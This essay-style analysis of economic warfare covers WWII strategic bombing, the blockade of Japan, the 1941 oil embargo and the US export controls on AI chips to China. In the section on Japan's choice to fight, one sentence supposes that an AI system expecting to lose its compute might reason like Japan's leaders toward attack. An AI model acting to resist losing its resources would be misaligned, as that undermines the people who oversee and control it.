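German industry had used ball bearings freely before the Schweinfurt raids, so engineers could find many places to do without them. Synthetic petrol was already a substitute. The government had paid heavily for the plants in the 1930s because it expected a blockade, and oil had been scarce throughout the war. Harrison argues that the campaign is consistent with Olson's theory because even the least valuable remaining use of fuel was important. For the Luftwaffe, by the summer of 1944, that use was training pilots.

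Germany also had nowhere else to buy fuel on the scale it needed, whereas it could buy some bearings from Sweden and Switzerland. A bearing factory, unlike a fuel plant, could resume work one machine at a time.

But the Allies also attacked oil much harder. They dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the Schweinfurt bearing plants during the war, two-thirds of what they dropped on the Leuna oil plant alone, and after October 1943 they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. The aircraft industry recovered from the escorted raids of February 1944, which suggests that escorts alone would not have made every target vulnerable, although the Allies later suspended those attacks too. The evidence is strong that fuel was the better target, but it cannot show how German industry would have coped if bombers had returned to the bearing plants twice a month for a year.

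## Cutting transport: German railways and Japanese shipping

In the autumn of 1944, some Allied bombers kept German fuel plants shut while many others attacked the railways and canals that carried coal, steel and parts between factories. In the Pacific, American submarines and aircraft were sinking the ships that brought Japan its oil, ore and food. Arms production in both countries fell steeply once transport failed, although attacks on single industries had usually reduced it much less.

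### Why links differ from factories

Almost every way of adapting to a shortage involves moving something. After the Schweinfurt raids, German engine makers used stockpiled bearings, and in 1917 Britain imported its wheat from nearer ports. A country whose trains or ships have stopped can do neither. Its steelworks may have no coal even when there is plenty at the mines.

Suppose three coal mines supply three steelworks, and a direct railway line connects each mine to each steelworks, making nine lines. Each mine digs 30 wagonloads a day, each steelworks needs 30, and each line can carry 30. Trains cannot pass through one steelworks to reach another.

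If bombers destroy one mine, the works lose a third of their coal. The government can still send a full 30 wagonloads to the works that makes shells and let the other two share the rest, so shell production does not fall. If the bombers cut any two lines, the works lose no coal, because the railway can always pair the mines and works in another way. The table shows how much coal still arrives on average as bombers cut more lines at random.

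| Lines cut | Wagonloads delivered per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 88 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 9 | 0 |

The first three cuts reduce deliveries by 2 wagonloads a day, the next three by 28 and the last three by 60. An attacker needs six cuts to do as much harm as destroying one mine, and one who stopped after three would conclude that railways were a poor target. But after six cuts the government has also lost much of its power to choose who goes without coal. If those cuts happen to include every line to the shell works, it stops production even while coal piles up at the mines.

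Harrison uses this difference to explain why bombing transport succeeded when bombing factories had mostly failed. When bombers knocked out one plant, other parts of the economy compensated, but they relied on the railways and canals to do so. Germany had no substitute for these except its stockpiles, and dispersing factories had increased its dependence on them.

### The campaign against German railways and canals

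As early as 1942, the American air plan *AWPD 42* listed eight marshalling yards (where railway workers sort wagons into trains) that served the Ruhr. It predicted that heavy attacks on them would throw the region's transport into chaos. It also listed seven targets on the inland waterways, which carried about a quarter of Germany's internal traffic.

The Allies could not attack transport on a large scale until 1944, when escort fighters had weakened the German air force. They first concentrated on the railways of northern France, to keep German reinforcements away from the invasion beaches. From September, with most of France in Allied hands, they turned to the railways and canals of Germany. Of all the bombs the Allied strategic air forces dropped on Axis Europe during the war, 27% were aimed at transport and 11% at oil.

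The British bombing survey tried to show in three steps that this campaign had brought down German arms production. It first examined Germany's loss of territory and found that this had little direct effect on arms output before 1945, about six months after output had peaked. It then compared monthly freight in the 31 districts of the German state railway during 1944. Freight fell steeply from August in the 23 districts that the Allies bombed, but did not fall in the other eight. Finally, the survey compared freight with arms output from June 1944 to March 1945 and found that output fell one or two months after freight did. This delay makes sense because factories could run for a while on stored coal and parts.

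The comparison of districts is good evidence that bombing stopped the trains, but the Allies did not choose the districts at random. They had reason to bomb the busiest ones and those nearest the front, where freight traffic might have fallen anyway as the fighting approached.

The link from freight to arms output is weaker. It rests on ten monthly figures from a period when, as Harrison says, everything was collapsing at once. A German report, *Sammelbericht, 30/10/44* (1944), discusses railway disruption but also a labour shortage in the arms industry, because the army was conscripting its workers. Arms output had also peaked in July, before the steep fall in freight began, so something else probably started the decline. The survey's lead author, Solly Zuckerman, had favoured extending the railway attacks into Germany, so he was again judging a policy he had supported.

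Brauer and van Tuyll accept that the campaign worked, but they think it did so by keeping finished weapons and troops from reaching the front, not by reducing production. Harrison answers that there is ample evidence of paralysed industry in the Ruhr, enough to reject the idea that production was unaffected. Both effects could easily have occurred, since the same trains carried coal to the factories and tanks to the army.

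Brauer and van Tuyll also find that each extra ton of bombs stopped less freight as the campaign grew between September and December 1944, the opposite of the pattern in the nine-line example. Many later bombs may have fallen on lines that were already out of use. Their figures also don't account for delays or repairs, so they may be too crude to be conclusive.

### Oil or railways?

The British survey concluded that the attacks on oil and on railways "were the only two that achieved their essential object". But it disagreed with the American survey about which mattered more. The Americans thought the Allies should have bombed the oil plants sooner and more often. The British thought even the final collapse of fuel supplies was due more to the attack on the railways, which cut the plants off from their suppliers and left fuel stocks stranded.

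The American case for bombing oil is convincing for aviation petrol, because production had almost stopped by September 1944, when the main attack on German railways was only beginning. The British case for bombing railways is stronger for the army's fuel, which Germany kept making but struggled to deliver, and stronger still for arms production as a whole, since the oil raids did not stop coal or steel from reaching the factories.

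A planner with bombers to spare would have wanted to attack both oil and railways. The oil campaign took well under half as many bombs as the railway campaign, and it grounded the German air force, which made every later raid safer. Railways were the better target for an attacker who could already hit many places at once.

### Japan's dependence on ships

Japan's transport links were easier to cut because most crossed the sea. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) estimates that before the war Japan imported about a fifth of its food and a third of its industrial raw materials. It imported all of its rubber and bauxite (aluminium ore) and more than half of its iron ore, coking coal and oil. Even domestic coal travelled by ship, because the main mines were on the northern and southern islands and most of the factories were on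 Honshu, between them.

Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant ships over 500 tons each. (Shipping tons here are gross tons, which measure a ship's internal volume.) The army and navy took 4.1 million tons, leaving 1.9 million for the civilian economy. The government expected the military to return many of its ships after the first conquests, but constant fighting kept them in military service. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities also ran their fleets separately, so empty ships often passed each other going in opposite directions.

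Japanese planners had barely prepared to protect this fleet. Merchant ships began the war unarmed, and some later carried wooden dummy guns. The navy had few escorts and sent ships out in unprotected groups, which suffered heavy losses.

### The submarine campaign

American submarines did less damage at first than Japan's weak defences would have allowed. Only about 35 were on patrol at the end of 1942, and for much of the first two years many of their torpedoes ran too deep or failed to explode. The US Navy had largely corrected these faults by 1944, according to Far Outliers (2022), a history blog.

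Submarine attacks then rose from an average of 77 a month in the first half of 1943 to 115 in the first half of 1944 and 172 in the second half. Good intelligence helped submarines find convoys, and patrol aircraft reported other targets. The table gives, in millions of tons, the shipping sunk by submarines and aircraft and the shipping Japan added to its fleet.

| Year | Sunk by submarines | Sunk by aircraft | Added to the fleet |
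|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.6 | About 0.2 | About 1.8 in 1942 and 1943 together |
| 1943 | 1.4 | Under 0.4 | Included above |
| 1944 | 2.4 | 1.2 | About 1.7 |

These figures come from more than one count and leave out losses to mines and accidents, as well as ships too badly damaged to sail, so the fleet shrank by more than they imply. Far Outliers puts the fleet at nearly 6.4 million tons in 1941 and less than 2.5 million at the end of 1944, although Japanese yards were launching far more ships than before the war.

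Japan eventually ran convoys on all its important routes. Convoys had saved Britain's trade in 1917, but Japan had too few escorts, and those it had lacked good equipment for detecting submarines. Each ship also delivered less cargo in convoy, because it had to wait for others to assemble, take a roundabout route and sail at the speed of the slowest ship. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), convoys and detours cut the freight carried per ship by 43% in the last months of the war.

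The different forms of attack also made each other more effective. A convoy gave some protection against submarines but made a better target for aircraft. Ships that sheltered from submarines in harbour were exposed to raids from aircraft carriers. A raid on the Pacific base of Truk in February 1944 sank 186,000 tons of shipping in two days. Mines in shallow water later drove ships into deeper water, where submarines could reach them.

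By the end of the war, 8.9 million tons of Japanese shipping had been sunk or put out of action. Submarines accounted for 55% of that tonnage, aircraft for 31% and mines for 9%. *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses* credits American forces with a smaller total, 2,117 merchant ships of 7.9 million tons. The United States lost 52 submarines.

American submarine crews had no specific orders to hunt tankers until 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that if they had concentrated on tanker routes from mid-1942, Japan might have run seriously short of fuel at the end of 1943 instead of a year later. That is plausible, since Japan would have needed time to switch its shipyards to building tankers, but American torpedoes were still unreliable for much of that period.

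### Mining Japan's harbours

By early 1945 Japan's remaining ships mostly kept to the waters between Japan, Korea and northern China, where submarines had more trouble reaching them. On 27 March, B-29 bombers from the Mariana Islands began dropping mines at night in the channels and harbours these ships used. By the end of the war they had laid 12,034 mines in roughly 1,500 flights and lost about 15 aircraft.

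Nearly half of the mines, 5,343, went into the Shimonoseki Strait between Honshu and Kyushu, the most important crossroads for Japanese shipping. The bombers then mined the Inland Sea, the ports of north-western Japan and finally those of Korea. From mid-May they mined the same waters often, instead of laying large fields once or twice a month. As with the German fuel plants, the attackers had to renew the damage before the defenders could undo it.

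The mines sank or disabled more than 670,000 tons of shipping, and after April they accounted for half of all the ships sunk or damaged. They also delayed ships they didn't hit, because captains had to avoid mined ports or wait outside them. Many damaged ships could not reach the repair yards, which already had half a million tons of damaged shipping waiting.

When Japan surrendered, it had about 650,000 tons of usable steel ships in home waters, or 11% of its original fleet. If each ship carried 43% less than before, the fleet could have moved about 6% of its former freight. Recorded freight in August 1945 was 8% of the October 1942 peak.

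The bombers did not attack Japan's railways as systematically as Germany's. Only two main lines ran the length of Honshu, so trains had far fewer alternative routes than in Germany. The survey calculated that 650 bomber flights carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the network into isolated pieces, and that a similar or somewhat larger effort each month would have kept it cut. The Americans dropped 104,000 tons on Japanese cities. The estimate is untested, but even if it was too low by a factor of five, cutting the railways would have taken far fewer bombs than were dropped on the cities.

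### What stopped arriving

Imports of 16 major bulk goods fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. The main shortages developed as follows:

- **Oil:** Imports peaked in August 1943 and stopped by April 1945. As in Germany, the air force cut back pilot training. New Japanese pilots were flying with little more than 100 hours' experience by the end of the war, compared with 600 for Americans.
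- **Ore and coal:** Imports of both had fallen by two-thirds by mid-1944. Steel production dropped from 7.8 million tons in 1943 to 5.9 million in 1944, even though Japan had built mills that could have made 13.6 million tons with good materials.
- **Bauxite:** Imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944 to 30,000 in the third, and aircraft makers had almost no reserve.
- **Food:** The average diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,900 in 1944 and 1,680 by summer 1945. That spring the government gave most of its remaining shipping to food and salt, which ended imports of iron ore.

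The Japanese government kept production of aircraft, which it most needed, rising until September 1944 by taking steel from tanks, lorries and civilian uses. But replacing lost ships eventually took 35% of the steel Japan used. By the end of 1944 low-priority uses had too little steel left to make up for further losses, and total arms production began to fall in November. This resembles the sequence in Broadberry and Harrison's multi-period model, in which each round of adaptation leaves less to give up in the next.

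The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the loss of imports would have cut Japanese war production to 40–50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945, even if no bombs had fallen on Japan. Actual industrial output in July was about 60% below the peak. Much of the bombing therefore destroyed factories that had little raw material left, such as refineries without oil.

The survey offered this figure as its opinion, but its study of factories in 39 cities gives it some support. In July, output in plants undamaged by bombs was 46% below its peak. These plants had gained some work from damaged ones, but they had also lost workers and suppliers to the raids. If those effects roughly cancelled out, the blockade would explain most of the fall.

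### Why Japan surrendered

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. The United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, the same day the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan. Japan still had about two million troops and 9,000 aircraft in its home islands, and people have argued ever since about what persuaded its leaders to surrender.

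The U.S. Navy's *US Navy at War* attributed Japan's defeat to its loss of command of the sea, which deprived it of imports and of the islands from which Americans bombed its cities. The survey gave more weight to air power. It concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. The August 1945 report by CINCPAC, the American Pacific command, listed bombing, the atomic bombs, Soviet entry and the blockade as causes but left others to judge their relative importance.

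The survey's certainty is hard to accept given its own account of the Japanese government. On 20 June, when the blockade was nearly complete, Emperor Hirohito asked for a plan to end the war. Yet the six-man council that directed the war split evenly over the Allied terms and remained split after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the emperor, who chose to surrender. Japan had also been asking the Soviet Union to mediate, so the Soviet attack ended its main hope of better terms. Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came three days apart, so nobody can measure their effects separately.

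Most likely, the blockade and earlier defeats had made a long war impossible, and the atomic bombs and Soviet entry determined when Japan's leaders admitted this. Without the bombs and Soviet entry, the war might well have ended before 1946, but the council had held out through the spring and summer of 1945 and could have held out for some months more.

Many people would have died in those months too. Air attacks had killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians in nine months, including 100,000 in the two atomic bombings, and about 8.5 million people had left the cities. But a longer blockade would have worsened the hunger, which was already making tuberculosis and beriberi, a vitamin-deficiency disease, more common. The survey's railway plan would have used far fewer bombs, but it would also have kept farm produce from reaching the cities.

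Harrison argues that an attacker can rarely deny supplies to an army without punishing civilians. He adds that the laws of war no longer allow an attacker to justify starving or killing civilians on this scale.

### Does economic warfare replace fighting?

Harrison concludes that economic warfare and combat are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more effective. Many advocates of blockade and bombing had hoped to avoid battles with heavy losses. But Allied bombers could attack railways all over Germany only after their escorts had beaten the German fighters, and American forces began mining Japanese waters only after capturing the Mariana Islands, which were within range of Japan's ports.

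Japan also lost supplies that it shipped out to its army. Of these, 17% sank in 1943, 30% in 1944 and 50% in 1945, so its soldiers fought with much less than the factories had made. The historian Phillips O'Brien estimates that by 1944 only a minority of German and Japanese war-making potential reached a battle, with the rest lost before production, in the factories or on the way to the front.

Harrison admits that complementarity is hard to show directly. In all his main cases, the side that cut supplies was also fighting, and a side strong enough to win battles could usually mount a blockade as well. These cases therefore provide no evidence of what a blockade alone would have achieved in a long war. However, the most damaging attacks on transport usually came after victories in combat.

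Pape's test is whether an adversary gives in before its forces are beaten. Germany did not, so he counts the bombing campaign as a failure. Harrison replies that winning by bombing alone was sometimes a hope but never the plan, and that a campaign which shortened the war did not fail. This is a good defence of bombing transport in a war already under way, but it does not support using economic warfare instead of fighting, and on that question Harrison and Pape largely agree.

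Japan passes Pape's test because it surrendered before an invasion, with a large army intact. But its surrender can't be attributed to the blockade alone, since Japan had also lost its navy, its outlying islands and large parts of its cities.

The submarines are the best evidence against Harrison, because they were sinking ships deep inside Japanese waters well before the United States controlled the sea or the air there. But they did not close the routes by themselves. Japan kept sending convoys to Singapore, despite terrible losses, until March 1945, when American forces were about to land on Okinawa.

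## Judging whether denial will provoke an attack: Japan in 1941

Until the summer of 1941, Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which then cut off sales to restrain Japanese expansion. A little over four months later, on 7 December, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. It went to war partly to get oil, but later lost much of that oil when American submarines sank its tankers.

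### How a licensing system became an embargo

Japan had been trying to conquer China since 1937. The United States opposed this but did not want to fight over it, so it restricted trade. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, describes the steps. The American government ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. In July it stopped sales of aviation petrol and some grades of steel and scrap iron. By early 1941 the ban also covered all scrap iron, finished steel, copper and several other metals.

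President Franklin Roosevelt still let Japan buy ordinary oil. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, and 75–80% of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source large enough was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and Roosevelt feared that an embargo would lead Japan to invade it.

Roosevelt explained this to the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, on 24 July 1941, as Japan was occupying southern French Indochina, within reach of the Indies. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941) records that Roosevelt offered to seek an international agreement making Indochina neutral if Japan withdrew. Nothing came of the offer, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States.

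The freeze left oil sales legal, but Japanese buyers needed one permit to export the oil and another to pay for it with frozen dollars. On 31 July Roosevelt approved the policy recommended in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*. It banned exports of oil that could be made into aviation fuel and limited other petroleum products to the amounts sold in 1935–36. The Nelson Evening Mail's *No Oil for Japan* (1941) reported these limits accurately, although its headline implied a total ban.

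The headline turned out to be right. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) was refusing oil applications that had no export licence, and it had not decided whether to release frozen money while Japan still had other dollars to spend. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated the committee that handled applications. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, he wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" and said it would not provoke war. Roosevelt, who was away that month meeting Winston Churchill, learned when he returned that oil exports had stopped, and he did not restart them.

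Historians disagree about who was responsible for the embargo. 안 (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, outlines the two standard explanations. Irvine Anderson blamed bureaucratic confusion, while Jonathan Utley thought Acheson had imposed the embargo on his own authority. Both believed that Roosevelt had meant to keep selling some oil, and the policy he approved on 31 July supports this view. But Roosevelt had about three months to reverse the embargo before Pearl Harbor, so by the autumn he shared responsibility for it.

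### How long the oil would last

In late October the head of Japan's Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, told ministers and military chiefs what would happen to the country's oil supply if it went to war in early December and captured the oil fields to the south. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar account of Japanese planning, gives the forecasts for stocks and new oil. The consumption figures are calculated from those forecasts, so they may leave out oil produced at home.

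| Year of war | Stock at start, million tons | Oil from captured fields | Use | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Japan's oil use in the first year averaged about 560,000 tons a month. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about 15 months without captured oil. Record puts the stock at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, or roughly 400,000 tons a month.

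Some Japanese leaders gave shorter estimates. On 6 September Suzuki said that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict civilian rationing. That is hard to believe, because to use up 8.4 million tons in ten months, Japan would have had to consume 840,000 tons a month, far more than his own board forecast for the first year of war.

Waiting would still have hurt Japan. If it had put off the war from December to March, it would have used about 1.2 million tons of oil. On the board's other assumptions, its oil would then have run out around the middle of the second year of war, as the board itself predicted. Even with a December start, the stock at the end of the second year would have covered only eleven days. Nobody could forecast output from captured oilfields or tanker losses that precisely, and Japan went on to lose far more ships than the board had assumed.

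Japan's military position was also getting worse. Its navy had 70% of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, but Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. American reinforcements for the Philippines, then an American possession, were due to be completed by March 1942. The Japanese army also wanted to finish most of its southern campaign before spring, when the Soviet Union could more easily attack Manchuria, the part of China that Japan had seized in 1931.

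### The autumn talks

In August Japan's prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, proposed a meeting with Roosevelt, but the Americans wanted the main disputes settled first. On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to keep negotiating while preparing for war, and to decide on war if by early October they saw no prospect of agreement.

The main obstacle was China. When Konoe met his senior ministers on 12 October, the foreign minister still thought an agreement was possible, according to JACAR, a Japanese historical archive. But the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw the army from China. Konoe resigned within days, and Tojo replaced him.

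The historian Louis Morton describes Japan's last two offers in *Japan's Decision for War*. In the first, Japan would have withdrawn most of its troops from China after a peace treaty but kept some there for about 25 years. The second did not include withdrawal from China. Japan would have withdrawn from southern Indochina, and the United States would have resumed trade, supplied oil and stopped interfering in Japan's dealings with China.

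American military planners wanted to reply with a temporary agreement to gain time to strengthen the Philippines. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, considered the second offer "virtually a surrender" and doubted that Japan would accept a temporary deal. China also strongly objected to one. On 26 November, Hull instead replied that Japan must leave both China and Indochina. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor sailed the same day, though it could still be recalled. Japan's leaders approved the war on 1 December.

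### Yield, wait or fight

Acheson had argued that no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. But leaders who expect a war to go badly may still choose it if they think the alternatives are worse.

Suppose Japan's leaders value keeping most of their conquests at 100 and total defeat at 0. If they think they have a 20% chance of keeping those conquests by fighting, then fighting is worth 20 to them. They will prefer war if they value yielding at 10, but not if they value it at 30.

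They could also wait three months and hope for a settlement. Suppose a tolerable settlement is worth 50, and their chance of success in war falls to 15% by the end of the wait. If q is the probability of getting the settlement, waiting is worth:

50q + 15(1 − q)

This is more than 20 only if q is above about 14%. If they kept receiving oil and their chance of success fell only to 19%, just a 3% chance of a settlement would make waiting worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show why a shrinking stock makes negotiation harder. An AI system that expected to lose its compute might reason the same way.

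Japanese leaders made similar comparisons. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoe in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence beyond that. At the end of November 1941, Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on without American trade and without a war. Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, thought Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and a leader who sees yielding as no better than defeat has reason to fight if there is any chance of success.

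This explains Japan's choice better than it explains the beliefs behind it. Japan planned to seize the south, defend it and make the war so damaging to the United States that it would settle. Record finds that Japan's army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. Attacking American territory also made a settlement much less likely.

Morton thinks Japan's biggest mistake may have been to attack the United States instead of only the British and Dutch colonies. In a February 1941 poll, just 39% of Americans were willing to risk war to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore. Japanese leaders assumed that the United States would fight even if Japan attacked only the colonies. Roosevelt did promise Britain a few days before Pearl Harbor that the United States would fight in that case, but he would have needed Congress to agree.

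### Did the embargo cause the war?

American officials had made conflicting predictions. Naval and military planners objected to the freeze because it might force Japan to fight for oil. Ruth Bacon, in *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, wrote that the State Department had long expected an embargo to push Japan towards the British and Dutch colonies. She thought an immediate move against them had become less likely since Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. In *Sanctions against Japan*, an army intelligence assessment, Sherman Miles (1941) predicted that sanctions would not force Japan into any aggression it was not already planning, or lead it to declare war on the United States.

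Japan's planning suggests that the embargo mattered a great deal. Before August 1941 the Japanese forces had no joint plan for fighting the United States, Britain and the Netherlands together. The freeze surprised them, and within about three weeks they had agreed on the outline of such a plan.

But Japan had been moving towards war before the freeze. It began training troops for the tropics in December 1940, and Yamamoto started work on the Pearl Harbor plan in January 1941. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders decided to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Record points out that earlier American restrictions, and the fear of harsher ones, had influenced that decision. The restrictions cannot explain the invasion of China, which began before they were imposed.

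Others blame the American terms. The historian John Toland argued that the United States could have kept Japan out of south-east Asia, and away from Germany, if it had not insisted on the liberation of China. The terms were also unclear to Japanese leaders. At the meeting that approved the war, the foreign minister said he believed the American demand to leave China included Manchuria, but he was not certain. But under a softer offer, Japan would have used American oil in its war against China.

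The embargo probably caused the war to start in 1941, although Japan's ambitions made a later war quite likely. Even a few months' delay could have mattered. Japan was counting on Germany to defeat the Soviet Union or at least dominate Europe, and Soviet forces began driving the Germans back from Moscow in the same week as the attack on Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942, Japanese leaders would have had much more reason to doubt a German victory and would have faced stronger defences in the Philippines.

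### Fear of blockade in the 1930s

The Axis powers prepared for a blockade partly by cutting imports. Broadberry and Harrison argue that the three countries also planned conquests to make themselves more self-sufficient, with Germany looking to eastern Europe, Italy to Africa and Japan to East Asia. Japanese leaders feared a blockade partly because of what had happened to Germany in the First World War.

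In *Economic Warfare in Modern History*, Broadberry and Harrison (2023) suggest that the League of Nations' threat of economic isolation may have deterred smaller states but encouraged Italy and Japan to act sooner. A threat can therefore provoke an attack long before a blockade would have done much damage.

This explains where and when the Axis powers attacked more convincingly than it explains why they wanted empires. All three governments also wanted conquest for ideological reasons and for prestige, and might well have pursued it without any threat of blockade.

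Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 was an early test of sanctions. The League of Nations restricted Italy's exports, its access to credit and its imports of arms and some war materials, but not its imports of oil. Britain and France feared a wider war, and much of the programme went unenforced. Italy had conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that summer.

Italy did not attack the countries that imposed sanctions on it, perhaps because it could win in Ethiopia without doing so. But it developed closer trade and military ties with Germany. Broadberry and Harrison think the half-hearted sanctions contributed to this, although the Italian and German governments already had much in common.

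### When an attack becomes more likely

Four conditions made an attack especially likely in 1941:

- **A visible deadline.** Japan's leaders could estimate when their oil would run out. If the United States had licensed enough to cover half of Japan's normal use, the stock would have lasted about three and a half years instead of 21 months. Japan would still have been falling behind in warships, so this would have reduced the pressure to attack without removing it.
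- **A strong force in hand.** Japan had ten aircraft carriers, against three American ones in the Pacific. The United States was sending long-range bombers to the Philippines as a deterrent, but the build-up was unfinished, which gave Japan another reason to attack early.
- **Supplies within reach.** The Dutch East Indies had oil, and Germany had occupied the Netherlands, so the colony was poorly defended. South Africa in 1985 had no such option when foreign banks stopped lending to it, because it could not capture their credit by force.
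- **Terms that look worse than war.** Record reports that Nomura proposed returning to the position before July, with Japan leaving southern Indochina and the United States lifting the oil embargo. The American army and navy chiefs supported the idea as a way to gain time. Tojo might have rejected a firm American offer on those lines, but he would have found it harder to argue that Japan had to choose between war and giving up its empire.

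## Denying advanced chips to China

The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 led to war within months, but the embargo on computers that the United States organised against the Soviet bloc lasted 45 years without provoking an attack. One likely reason, besides nuclear weapons, is that computers keep working while oil is burned, so Soviet leaders never faced a date when their computers would run out. The advanced chips that the United States has withheld from China since October 2022 also keep working, so Chinese leaders face no such date either.

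### The Cold War embargo on computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, its control lists focused on computing equipment and in the early years even included typewriters. No treaty bound CoCom's 17 members, and only the United States controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

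The Soviet bloc responded by spying and copying. Its main family of computers imitated IBM's System/360, and its agents bought Western machines through third countries. In the early 1980s the KGB obtained restricted controllers for machine tools from Toshiba Machine in Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company. Norwegian officials listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japanese officials registered them as an older, unrestricted model. Soviet submarines became quieter, and the United States banned imports of Toshiba products.

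Soviet organisations also wasted much of what they acquired. A truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer, and ministries asked several spy agencies for identical machines. The economists Vincent Geloso and Albrecht Ritschl, in a collection edited by Broadberry and Harrison, find that CoCom's economic effect was small compared with the costs of central planning. The waste that Galeev and Sastry describe would explain much of the Soviet lag in computing even without CoCom, though they think CoCom largely worked.

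This makes CoCom a poor guide to China, whose technology companies compete in world markets and recruit engineers from leading foreign chip firms. These companies can adapt better than Soviet ministries could. But they would also make better use of the chips, so denying China a chip probably does more harm than denying the Soviet Union a computer did.

### American controls since 2022

American rules introduced in October 2022 required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. The rules also covered many chips made abroad, mainly in Taiwan, because the United States claims control over foreign products made with American technology. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made some specially for them.

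| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips, and more types of machine covered |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets licences and quotas for most of the world; in May the new administration says it will not enforce it |
| January 2026 | Sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China become possible |
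| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The 2023 rules extended the controls on machines to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

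In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, loosened them considerably. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200, but it switched to reviewing applications case by case (BIS, 2026). The new rule capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers. The think tank IAPS estimated this cap at about 890,000 chips in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, and warned that nobody could reliably control who used the chips once they arrived.

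### Stockpiling and smuggling

By early 2025 Chinese customers had legally bought more than a million of the weaker chips designed to meet the export rules, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some went into stockpiles. Galeev and Sastry call the hoarding by Chinese companies and local governments inefficient. Stored chips also lose value as better ones appear, a problem German firms did not have when they stockpiled ball bearings.

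Smugglers supplied many of the restricted chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At roughly $35,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 chips. If the median estimate is right, most of the smuggled chips must have come by other routes or gone unrecorded by both countries.

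Prosecutors have caught little of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At the same price, that is fewer than 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of the median estimate.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting time on it in a data centre abroad. SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had "unfettered access" to chips outside China through cloud companies. Chinese firms may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports doubts about whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. The May 2026 guidance said that such subsidiaries needed licences. But according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, data centres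 that might have received chips without a licence could keep using them for the time being.

The best-known case involves Moonshot, a Beijing company that released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

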